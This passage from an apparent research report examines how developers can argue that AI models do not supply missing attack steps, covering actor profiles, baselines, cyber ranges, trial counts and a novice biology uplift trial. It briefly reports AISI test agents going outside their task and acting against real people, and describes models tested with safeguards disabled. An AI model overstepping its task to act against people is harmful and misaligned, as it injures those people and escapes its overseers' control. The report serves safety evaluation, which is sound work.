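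A model may also fail a whole task only because it plans badly, and a human who plans well could still use it for individual steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash often fell back on generic strategies or got stuck in loops, trying minor variations of the same approach. In *AEGIS*, one tool kept working on unpromising weaknesses where a skilled tester would have moved on. A human partner could correct such mistakes. Testers should record whether the model failed because it couldn't do a step or because it chose the wrong one. Only the first kind of failure supports a claim that the model can't supply a step.

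AI systems can supply some of the planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents that helps plan gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers used it to carry out successful experiments. This was legitimate laboratory work, and its success does not show how much the planning contributed. The review also warns that benchmark scores do not show an ability to complete experiments from start to finish.

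An assessor can treat integration as a necessary step on every route and test it directly, by giving participants the finished parts and asking them to assemble an attack on a practice system. The assessor can also test complete chains as a further check. For one type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues get a success rate of 8.4% by multiplying an earlier study's estimates for the separate phases, but 60% from evidence on the full chain. They do not resolve the difference. Leaving out a difficult integration step would have made the multiplied figure too high, so it can't explain the gap. The phase estimates may have been too low.

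### Evidence for completeness in cyber and biology

Incident records show which routes attackers have used, and cybersecurity has many such records. The October release of ATT&CK covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns. But these records mostly describe attackers who got far enough to be noticed. All thirteen attacks in the Google survey were chosen for their high impact, so the attackers had evidently managed the steps they needed. Records of people who tried and gave up would reveal more about the steps attackers lack, but they are much harder to collect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists both bottleneck analysis and a systematic mapping of historical operations as projects for the field.

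Expert review can catch omissions, depending on who the experts are and what they are asked to do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, four experts helped develop the list of scenarios, but only one reviewed each baseline model. The ten experts in the Google survey all had the same employer, so they may share blind spots. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that even the broad categories in overviews of catastrophic AI risk seem "fairly subjective". Having several experts draw up lists separately and then comparing the lists would be better than asking one expert to approve a finished list.

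It also helps if the people who draw up the list are not the ones arguing that the model is safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety case authors look for evidence of safety and unconsciously disregard other evidence. The paper recommends that a safety case use risk modelling results as evidence that the developer has identified all the key hazards.

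Exercises can uncover an overlooked route only if the participants are free to find one. In many capture-the-flag exercises, the designer has planted the weakness and knows the solution. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead tests models on real systems, with a fixed starting point and objective but no prescribed path. If a model or a human tester succeeds by a route that is not on the list, that route is a defeater for the claim that the list is complete. Many varied attempts that find no new route are some evidence for the claim, though a more capable attacker might still find one.

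There is far less evidence of every kind for biology. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that only 38 of the more than 200,000 events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events with biological agents between 1990 and 2020, so the total depends heavily on the source and its definitions. With so few events in either count, a route that attackers rarely choose may not appear at all. If attackers chose a route 2% of the time, independently of one another, it would have a 46% chance of being absent from 38 events and an 8% chance of being absent from 123. Past events also can't show which routes a new tool might make feasible.

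Exercises are more limited too. A cybersecurity team can attack a copy of a real system and then restore it, but nobody can responsibly carry out a biological attack to find out whether an unlisted route works. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, participants write an attack plan but do not carry it out. The framework also lets each study set its own scope, so two studies may not cover the same chain.

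This leaves assessors in biology relying mostly on expert judgement, and experts disagree about the bottlenecks, including tacit knowledge. The bottlenecks may also differ between actors. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, so a step that blocks a beginner may not block them. With so few cases to learn from, a developer's best option is to base the blocking-step claim on a step that every known route shares, and to acknowledge that there may be routes nobody has listed.

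## Describing the attackers and what they already have

A step that stops one attacker may be routine for another. If a developer claims that its model does not give novices any step they lack, nobody can test the claim until the developer specifies, in an actor profile, what those novices know, own and can afford. Without the profile, a tester would not know whom to recruit or which tools to allow.

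### What a profile must contain

Published profiles usually express an attacker's skill as a level of education or years of experience. This is too coarse for a claim about a particular step, because someone with a doctorate in chemistry may be a beginner at breaking into networks. A more useful profile records, for each step, whether the actor has done it before, has only studied it, or has done neither.

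An attacker's money and time limit which steps they can buy, how many times they can fail and try again, and how much help they can get from a model. If an attacker has $1,000 and the model needs $5,000 of computing to finish a step, the model does not supply that step to that attacker.

Materials include equipment, premises and access. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends that assessors consider materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities as well as a model's knowledge of biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. The profile should also list the actor's helpers and anyone the actor could hire or recruit.

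The profile should also include the actor's other AI tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI systems and specialised biological tools may together have capabilities that testers don't see when they evaluate each alone. If the profile includes such a tool, testers should let participants use it alongside the model.

The profile must also cover whether the attackers can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model answers a technical question correctly 40% of the time, independently at each attempt. An expert who can recognise a correct answer can ask five times and has a 92% chance of getting at least one. A novice who can't recognise one has to pick blindly, so their chance stays at 40%. If the stated threshold for supplying the step is a 50% chance of success, the model supplies it to the expert but not to the novice.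 The gap narrows when mistakes show up quickly. A novice can run a piece of software to see whether it works, but a failed laboratory procedure may waste weeks without revealing which instruction was wrong.

### Published schemes

Several published schemes sort attackers into types. The main ones differ in which attackers they cover and what criteria they use to separate the types.

| Scheme | Attackers covered | Lowest and highest type | What separates the types |
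|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template (seven tiers) | Cyberattackers | Non-technical novice; well-resourced state | Experience, budget, time, AI tools |
| RAND's operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) | Attackers trying to steal AI models from their developers | Amateur; well-resourced state | Capability and resources |
| Attacker tiers (AT1 to AT5) | Cyberattackers using AI against third parties | Low-skill, high-volume attacker; state-level operator | Skill, resources, typical attacks |
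| Biological actor tiers (BA1 to BA4) | Biological attackers | Novice with basic scientific education; state programme | Education, team, laboratory access |

Goemans and colleagues equate three tiers of their template with classes from RAND, an American research organisation: the non-technical novice with OC1, and the two state tiers with OC4 and OC5. But RAND designed its classes for model theft, which requires defeating one company's security, whereas a phishing gang can try thousands of victims and needs only a few to respond. Anterola and colleagues changed the assumptions about resources and capabilities when they adapted RAND's classes into the AT tiers, and they warn readers not to treat the two sets as equivalent.

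The cyber template has the most detailed profiles and is unusual in listing AI tools. Its novices use commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools, while its best-resourced states train their own systems on private data. But its budgets leave a large gap in the middle. The fourth tier, a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, has only $1,000. The template names the fifth tier, the "cybersecurity expert", without defining it, and the sixth has $1 million to $10 million. A criminal gang with $100,000 fits none of the defined tiers, although such gangs are an obvious concern. The AT scheme covers such gangs better, since its third tier includes ransomware attacks on businesses.

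All these schemes rank attackers on a single scale, where skill and resources mostly rise together. But real attackers can be rich and unskilled, or skilled and short of time. Rating each of the seven attributes above (skill, money, time, materials, helpers, AI tools and judgement) separately, with just three levels each, would give 3⁷, or 2,187, profiles, which is more than developers can test.

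A ladder of attacker tiers also doesn't show which steps stop which attackers. In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues give each phase of an attack the same chance of success for every tier. In their biological model, they let the chance vary by tier but assign no values because there is too little evidence.

### A grid of steps and actors

The closest precedent for a step-by-actor grid is *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (Rose, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It rates how much particular AI capabilities would help each of four types of actor. Novices have less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. Highly skilled individuals have postdoctoral expertise in a specific field but limited access to laboratories. "Somewhat capable" groups have tens of researchers, and "moderately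 capable" groups have hundreds, with sophisticated facilities.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses these types and reports the ratings for two capabilities:

| AI capability | Novices | Highly skilled individuals | Somewhat capable groups | Moderately capable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level scientific knowledge and reasoning | Not listed | Considerable uplift | Considerable uplift | Considerable uplift |
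| Troubleshooting practical laboratory tasks | Significant uplift | Significant uplift | Significant uplift | Moderate uplift |

The ratings are experts' hypotheses, not measurements. They suggest that which actors benefit more can depend on the kind of help. Troubleshooting would help novices more than the largest groups, but every type of actor except novices is listed as one that scientific knowledge would help considerably.

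The rows are capabilities, so an assessor still has to match them to steps. Shanghai AI Lab links scientific knowledge mainly to choosing and designing an attack, and troubleshooting to the practical work. A rating such as "significant" also doesn't show whether the actor can now do the step. Help that raises someone's chance of success from 2% to 20% may be significant, but they would still probably fail. If a step counts as supplied once the chance of success reaches 50%, a rise from 45% to 55% would supply it. Shanghai AI Lab's summary gives each experiment a single risk zone, without separating the types of actor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group, and measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure individually.

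To support a step claim, each cell of the grid must give the actor's chance of completing the step without the model and the chance with it. In this invented example, the stated level is again 50%.

| Step | Novice | Specialist | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20% → 60% | 70% → 80% | 20% → 60% |
| Obtaining materials | 10% → 15% | 60% → 60% | 90% → 90% |
| Practical work | 2% → 5% | 75% → 80% | 10% → 20% |
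| Specialised analysis | 1% → 5% | 30% → 70% | 1% → 5% |
| Steps still missing with the model | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The model supplies one step to each actor, but only the specialist can then finish the attack.

### Does clearing the "easiest" scenarios clear the rest?

A developer who tested this model only on novices would find that they still lacked three steps, and might well declare the model safe. The cyber template comes close to recommending this approach because it favors the "easiest" risk models.

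When a model acts alone, it makes sense to start with the easiest scenarios, because a model that fails at elementary tasks will usually fail at advanced ones. But when a human attacker uses the model, the simplest attack may require the most help from it. The novice in the grid needs help with all four steps and the specialist with only one, so the novice's scenario is the hardest for the model to enable, judged by the amount of help required.

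The same model also helps the specialist more than the novice. It raises the specialist's chance of succeeding at the analysis by 40 percentage points and the novice's by only 4, because the specialist knows what to ask and can reject a wrong answer. The ratings from Rose and colleagues fit this pattern for scientific knowledge, but not for troubleshooting.

Goemans and colleagues reduce the first problem by asking only whether the model lifts an actor to a higher tier, which requires much less than a completed attack. That still doesn't show whether an actor already in a higher tier lacks a single specialised step. Anterola and colleagues observe that many current biological evaluations focus on novices, which makes it hard to see how the help available to experts is changing.

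Testing should therefore start with the actors closest to success, which here means the specialist. Novices still need their own tests if the risk estimate depends on how many of them there are, or if the model might help them with something specialists don't use it for.

### Groups that pool their skills

Attackers can also fill each other's gaps. Suppose one person lacks steps 3 and 4 of an attack, another lacks steps 4 and 5, and a model supplies step 4. Working alone, the first is still stuck at step 3 and the second at step 5. Together they lack only step 4, which the model supplies, so the blocking-step claim holds for each person alone but not for the pair.

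In the set notation, if a and b cooperate perfectly on route r,

M({a, b}, r) = M(a, r) ∩ M(b, r).

Two attackers working together lack only the steps that neither can do, and adding recruits can shorten that list but not lengthen it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, while organised groups can turn these into operational capacity by pooling skills and infrastructure.

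The formula exaggerates what real groups can do. Members have to find and trust one another, and any of them may quarrel or go to the police. Cooperation therefore adds steps, which the author should include in the group's profile. Nobody could list every possible group, but under the formula, a step that every plausible recruit lacks is still missing however the recruits combine. If a hired specialist could do the blocking step, the developer instead has to show that attackers could not hire one.

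### Who counts as a plausible actor

Both step claims cover only "plausible" actors, so a developer could make either claim true by excluding the actors who would make it false. The developer needs to give a reason for the plausibility cut-off that a reviewer can check, such as a minimum expected rate of attempts.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups. He divides them into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. For each type, he estimates how many people there are, what share could do the main laboratory step, and how many of those able to carry out an attack would try in a given year. He compares the present with a future in which AI can coach people through both laboratory work and operational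 planning.

Multiplying his rounded figures gives the expected number of attempts by people able to do the laboratory step, before allowing for those the authorities would stop. At present, people with biology doctorates account for about 0.9 attempts per century, science and engineering graduates for 0.6, and everyone else for 0.2. In the scenario with AI, these figures rise to about 1.8, 13 and 4. The science and engineering graduates' share of attempts rises from a third to more than two thirds.

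If a developer set the cut-off at 0.7 attempts per century and applied it to the present figures, only people with biology doctorates would count as plausible, and the developer would leave out the group that AI makes most dangerous. The cut-off should therefore use the number of attempts expected with the model available. Part of the increase comes from ability, but Righetti also doubles his estimate of the yearly rate of attempts among able people in both less specialised groups, so records of past attempts are an incomplete guide to who will try. The absolute figures are very uncertain. The six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his estimates gave similar medians but wide ranges.

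States, by contrast, may already have every step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects them to gain less relative to their existing capabilities, but warns that a modest improvement could matter more when they combine it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the 2024 ratings, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people should be "deeply concerned" about AI uplift even to the Russian Federation. A state may lack a step towards something new even if it has all the steps for a known attack. An author who excludes states from a claim about a step should say so, because leaving out an actor by mistake adds to the doubt about the whole argument.

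### Evidence of what actors can already do

Righetti's estimates also show how much ability can vary among people who fit the same profile. He estimates that without the future AI, the laboratory step could be done by about 20% of the 150,000 people with biology doctorates (30,000 people), 1% of the 20 million science and engineering graduates (200,000), and 0.1% of the 200 million others (200,000). By his estimates, the claim "a science graduate can't do this step" would be wrong about 200,000 people, even though it holds for 99% of graduates.

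In the scenario with AI, the share of able graduates rises to 11%, or 2.2 million people. A tester who recruited typical graduates would still see 89% of them fail and might conclude that the model does not supply the step to graduates, even though the number who could do it had grown elevenfold. Developers should either divide a varied group into narrower profiles or report the share of its members whom the model raises above the stated level.

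Estimates like these are especially hard to check in biology. Anterola and colleagues find that no published biological exercise combines an explicit baseline, separate estimates for every stage, coverage of the whole attack and validation across companies. A developer will often be unsure whether an actor already has a step, and the cautious assumption depends on the claim. For the blocking-step claim, the developer should assume that the actor has the step, which leaves one fewer barrier to rely on. For the strong step claim, the developer should assume that the actor lacks it, because the model might then supply it. If actors have no missing steps once they are credited with doubtful abilities, neither claim applies to them, and the developer has to treat them as fully equipped attackers.

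### Choosing the baseline

The "without the model" figures in the grid depend on which other tools the actor is assumed to have. Suppose the specialist's 30% chance of completing the analysis assumes only internet search. The chance would be 25% with the tools of 2021 and 65% with today's other AI models. The new model raises it to 70%. It therefore supplies the step if the baseline is internet search or the tools of 2021, but not if the baseline is today's other models, because a specialist who has those is no longer missing the step.

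The choice of baseline determines what a test measures. A comparison with internet search estimates how much the model helps someone who has no other AI. The tester has to decide whether to allow AI-written search results, since they would bring AI into the comparison group. A comparison with the tools of a past year measures the accumulated change since then, but it is difficult to run because today's volunteers can't forget what they have learned from AI. It also mixes the model's effect with that of every other tool introduced since. A comparison with today's models measures what this release adds. Companies do not agree on which baseline to use. Anterola and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology with Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which they read as a comparison with a world "without generative AI".

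The present-day baseline suits the blocking-step claim, but used alone it can make every new model look harmless compared with the last. Suppose an actor has a 10% chance of completing a step, and each of five successive models adds 9 percentage points. A developer who ignores improvements of less than 10 points would approve all five, and the chance would reach 55%. A fixed threshold of 50% would flag the fifth model, which raises the chance from 46% to 55%. It would not flag a sixth, because the actor's chance would already be above 50% and the step would no longer count as missing.

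If two competing companies each release a model that supplies an attacker's last missing step, each can correctly say that its own model adds nothing because the attacker could use the other's. But the attacker would be blocked if both companies withdrew their models.

A developer can guard against this by reporting results against two baselines, one that includes today's other models and one that stays fixed from release to release. The developer should also name any actor who lacked a step in the previous safety case but no longer does, and say which tool supplied it. It also matters whether attackers could lose access to that tool. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an openly released model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. Attackers therefore keep access to such a model. But a rival can withdraw its hosted model or restrict who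 uses it, so a developer who relies on a rival's hosted model to show that its own model adds nothing should also report the result without the rival's model.

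## Testing the model alone on single steps

When an attacker hands a whole step over to a model, the model's failure on a proxy task supports the claim that it cannot supply the step only if the test meets four conditions:

- The proxy task is no harder than the real step.
- The pass mark is no higher than the success rate an attacker would need.
- The testers get at least as much out of the model as the attacker could.
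- They run enough trials to tell a model that never succeeds from one that seldom does.

### An attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model. Anterola and colleagues give the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, drawing mainly on a paper by Folkerts and colleagues.

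| Model | Average steps completed | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 |

No run of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 completed an attack, so the results fit the claim that neither model can carry out a whole attack. But Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average. Whether that matters depends on which of those steps a real attacker lacked, and neither the completion rate nor the average shows that.

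Other evidence suggests that novices lacked some of these steps. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave capture-the-flag exercises to agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. In an earlier trial, people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones. The agents solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The exercises differ from the steps of AISI's range, so the comparison is indirect. Still, the strong step claim was probably false of Opus 4.6, even though the model never finished the range. The blocking-step claim may have held for novices, who would also have struggled with the steps after the point where the model stalled.

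To defend the blocking-step claim, though, a developer has to name a step the model cannot do, and a run that stalls leaves the later steps untested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak against such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

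The cause of a stall can also be unclear. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence. This is another reason to start some runs with the earlier steps already complete.

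### The proxy task and the pass mark

AISI's two older ranges are easier than most real targets. They have no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. AISI therefore cannot say whether a model that completes them could attack a well-defended system. An easier test is an advantage for an inability argument, as with the Mechanical Turk task. But the ranges begin after the attacker has gained access, so they provide no evidence about that step.

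A test can also be harder than the real step. If the model has to work without human correction, or runs out of computing budget, it may fail at something it could do for an attacker.

Anterola and colleagues choose their indicators of cyber risk by three criteria: current models have not mastered the test, other groups have replicated it, and it bears directly on the risk. They rejected Cybench because models already scored about 93%. In July 2026 they made The Last Ones their main indicator, although no other group had yet replicated its results. AISI has since moved on to harder ranges, the newest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s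 hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts this at 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but also reports a misconfiguration, so the exact rates deserve some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had reported that it performed best on The Last Ones.

Choosing the pass mark means asking how often an attacker needs the model to succeed. AISI often reports the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. That is a sensible measure of reliability, but an attacker who can try again needs far less. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is

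1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, fourteen independent attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success. If one failure would alert the victim and end the attack, the attacker needs a high chance of success on the first attempt.

The number of attempts depends largely on price. AISI says one run on its ranges costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The non-expert in the cyber template has up to $1,000, which pays for eleven runs. Suppose a step counts as supplied once the attacker's overall chance reaches 50%, and failed runs do the attacker no harm beyond the money spent. Eleven attempts reach that level when p is about 6%, so 6% is the right pass mark for this attacker. A tester who required the model to succeed in half its attempts would set the pass mark about eight times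 too high.

### What zero successes can show

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
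| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on The Last Ones as "< 0.05", based on no successes in 15, 10 and 10 runs respectively. The trials alone do not support that. A model with a 20% success rate would fail all ten runs in about one of every nine such tests. Anterola and colleagues do allow for this uncertainty elsewhere, giving a range of roughly 3% to 56% for a model that succeeds twice in ten runs. The three models also completed few steps on average, which is some further reason to think they were far from finishing. But to get a 5% limit from that, an analyst would need to model how success at one step affects success at the next.

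The evidence for two of these models is weaker still. AISI gave the full 100 million tokens to only five runs of Opus 4.5 and five of GPT-5.3 Codex, and stopped their other runs at 10 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model has completed this range with a budget below 30 million. The shorter runs are therefore almost no evidence of whether the models could finish, and five failures per model leave an upper limit of 45% on each model's success rate.

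Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should apply stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on this range is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. A single success is enough to meet this test. They want developers to fix the number of runs in advance, but too few runs could miss a real capability. With ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of never succeeding, and so of not triggering the safeguards.

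For the attacker with $1,000, testers need to show that the success rate is below about 6%, which takes 48 straight failures. If a step counts as supplied when the attacker's overall chance of success reaches 50%, testers need about 4.3 straight failures for every attempt the attacker can afford. At $85 a run, 48 runs cost about $4,100, and the 59 runs needed to get below 5% cost about $5,000. Tests of single skills are cheaper. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run cost about $10 even with a limit of 50 million tokens. The total grows with the number of steps, but for a large AI company, cost is a poor reason to stop at ten runs.

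Repeating one test many times does not show that a model is unable to do a step in general. Fifty-nine failures on one network put an upper bound on the success rate only for that network and agent software. Another network may have a weakness that the model can find. To support a claim about the step in general, testers should spread their runs over many versions of it and report each version's results separately, because an average can hide a version that the model nearly always solves.

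### The computing budget

A cap on computing can make a capable model fail. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pass mark were 6%, testing that model with only 2 million tokens would make it look incapable, even though it would pass easily with 50 million.

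AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks they could do with 80% reliability from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. Newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a fixed cap understates the newest models' abilities most. Extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. If biology is similar, larger budgets will matter less for questions that only an experiment can settle.

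An attacker with little money can still afford a lot of computing. At the price of Opus 4.6, $1,000 buys almost 1.2 billion tokens, enough for eleven runs of the length AISI allows or a single run nearly twelve times as long. Some openly released models cost far less. AISI estimates that a full-length range run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Constantin reports that even on Zero Energy, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra solution was $168. Testers should raise the budget until the success rate stops rising or the attacker's money would run out, and publish the success rate at each budget.

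### Elicitation that matches the attacker

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, covers this condition. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to state-of-the-art elicitation and, at a minimum, to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. They also commit to matching the tools and scaffolding that people are likely to use with the model. The chapter lists methods that include fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computing power.

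This wording ties elicitation to the actor profile. But the Code also makes the state of the art a minimum, so a developer cannot excuse careless prompting by saying that the case concerns only amateurs. The cyber template is less strict and accepts modest elicitation in such a case. The results of Sperisen and colleagues support the stricter rule. Their prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung. Ready-made agent software handled everything else, and an amateur who can install it gets the same help.

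Refusals are another source of misleading failures. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes trying to have AI agents fact-check a review of biosecurity tests and giving up after nearly every model refused. A test on such a model would measure its safeguards rather than its abilities. Under the Code, evaluators get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough staff to find refusals and software faults that lower scores. The Code also requires that results be valid and reproducible, but its appendix on evaluations sets no minimum number of trials.

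Giving a model everything an attacker has can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes cyber tests in which agents had internet access because attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents went well outside their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Real attackers don't face these restrictions, so if a model fails without a tool that the attacker would have, the developer should say so and treat the failure as weaker evidence of inability.

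### Biology

Biology has fewer model-only tests that could support an inability claim. Models already do too well on some kinds of step. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests are nearly saturated, meaning nearly every new model will pass. Passing does not prove that a model supplies the step to a given person, but a developer can no longer use the tests to argue that it doesn't.

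Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes newer tests that OpenAI reported in November 2026.

| Kind of step | Test of the model alone | Use for an inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing protocols, troubleshooting | AISI's comparisons with experts | Close to saturated |
| Predicting what an experiment will support | Bio-Probe, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics | Exploratory |
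| Inventing computational methods | EUREKA-Bench, which grades accuracy and novelty separately | Exploratory |
| Running a laboratory workflow | Simulated work on three harmless organisms | No threshold for concern |
| Thinking of new threats | Attempts by two experts to draw out ideas | A weak result, but narrow evidence |
| Obtaining materials, working by hand | None among these tests | None |

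The laboratory simulation, run by Sequitur Research, comes closest to testing a practical step. The model had to design an experiment, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once the run began. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test, so no score can support a claim in either direction. The design also fits few of the attackers in a typical profile. A model that fails alone might succeed with a person correcting it, and a novice would not have the advanced, well-equipped facility that the test gives the model.

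The test of whether the model could devise new threats produced the only clearly negative result in Turner's account. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and judged it weak at combining known ideas into new threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. The result is therefore relevant to novices, but a specialist would ask more specific questions and might get more out of the model. Many attackers could also skip the step of devising a new threat by using a known one.

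A blocking-step claim in biology would most naturally rely on the physical steps, which a test of the model alone cannot assess. A simulation can show whether a model chooses the right procedure, but not whether a person following the model's instructions would get it to work.

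## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Tests of a model alone can't show how well people would use its help. Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to find errors that testers planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why their own experiment failed. A developer who claims that a model does not supply a step to people therefore needs to watch people attempt that step.

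The usual method is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit volunteers who match an actor profile and split them into two groups. One group gets the baseline tools, usually internet search, and the other gets the same tools plus the model. Both groups attempt the same steps, and graders who don't know who had the model check the results against criteria set in advance. The two success rates fill in one cell of the step-by-actor grid, and the difference between them is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

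### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

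Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, and participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. All five tasks used low-risk materials. The three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) modeled the essential path to making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement task.

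Four of the 77 participants with models and five of the 76 without them succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rates for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the intervals come from the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
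|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
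| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059, and the gap was significant among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The group with models also got further before failing, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

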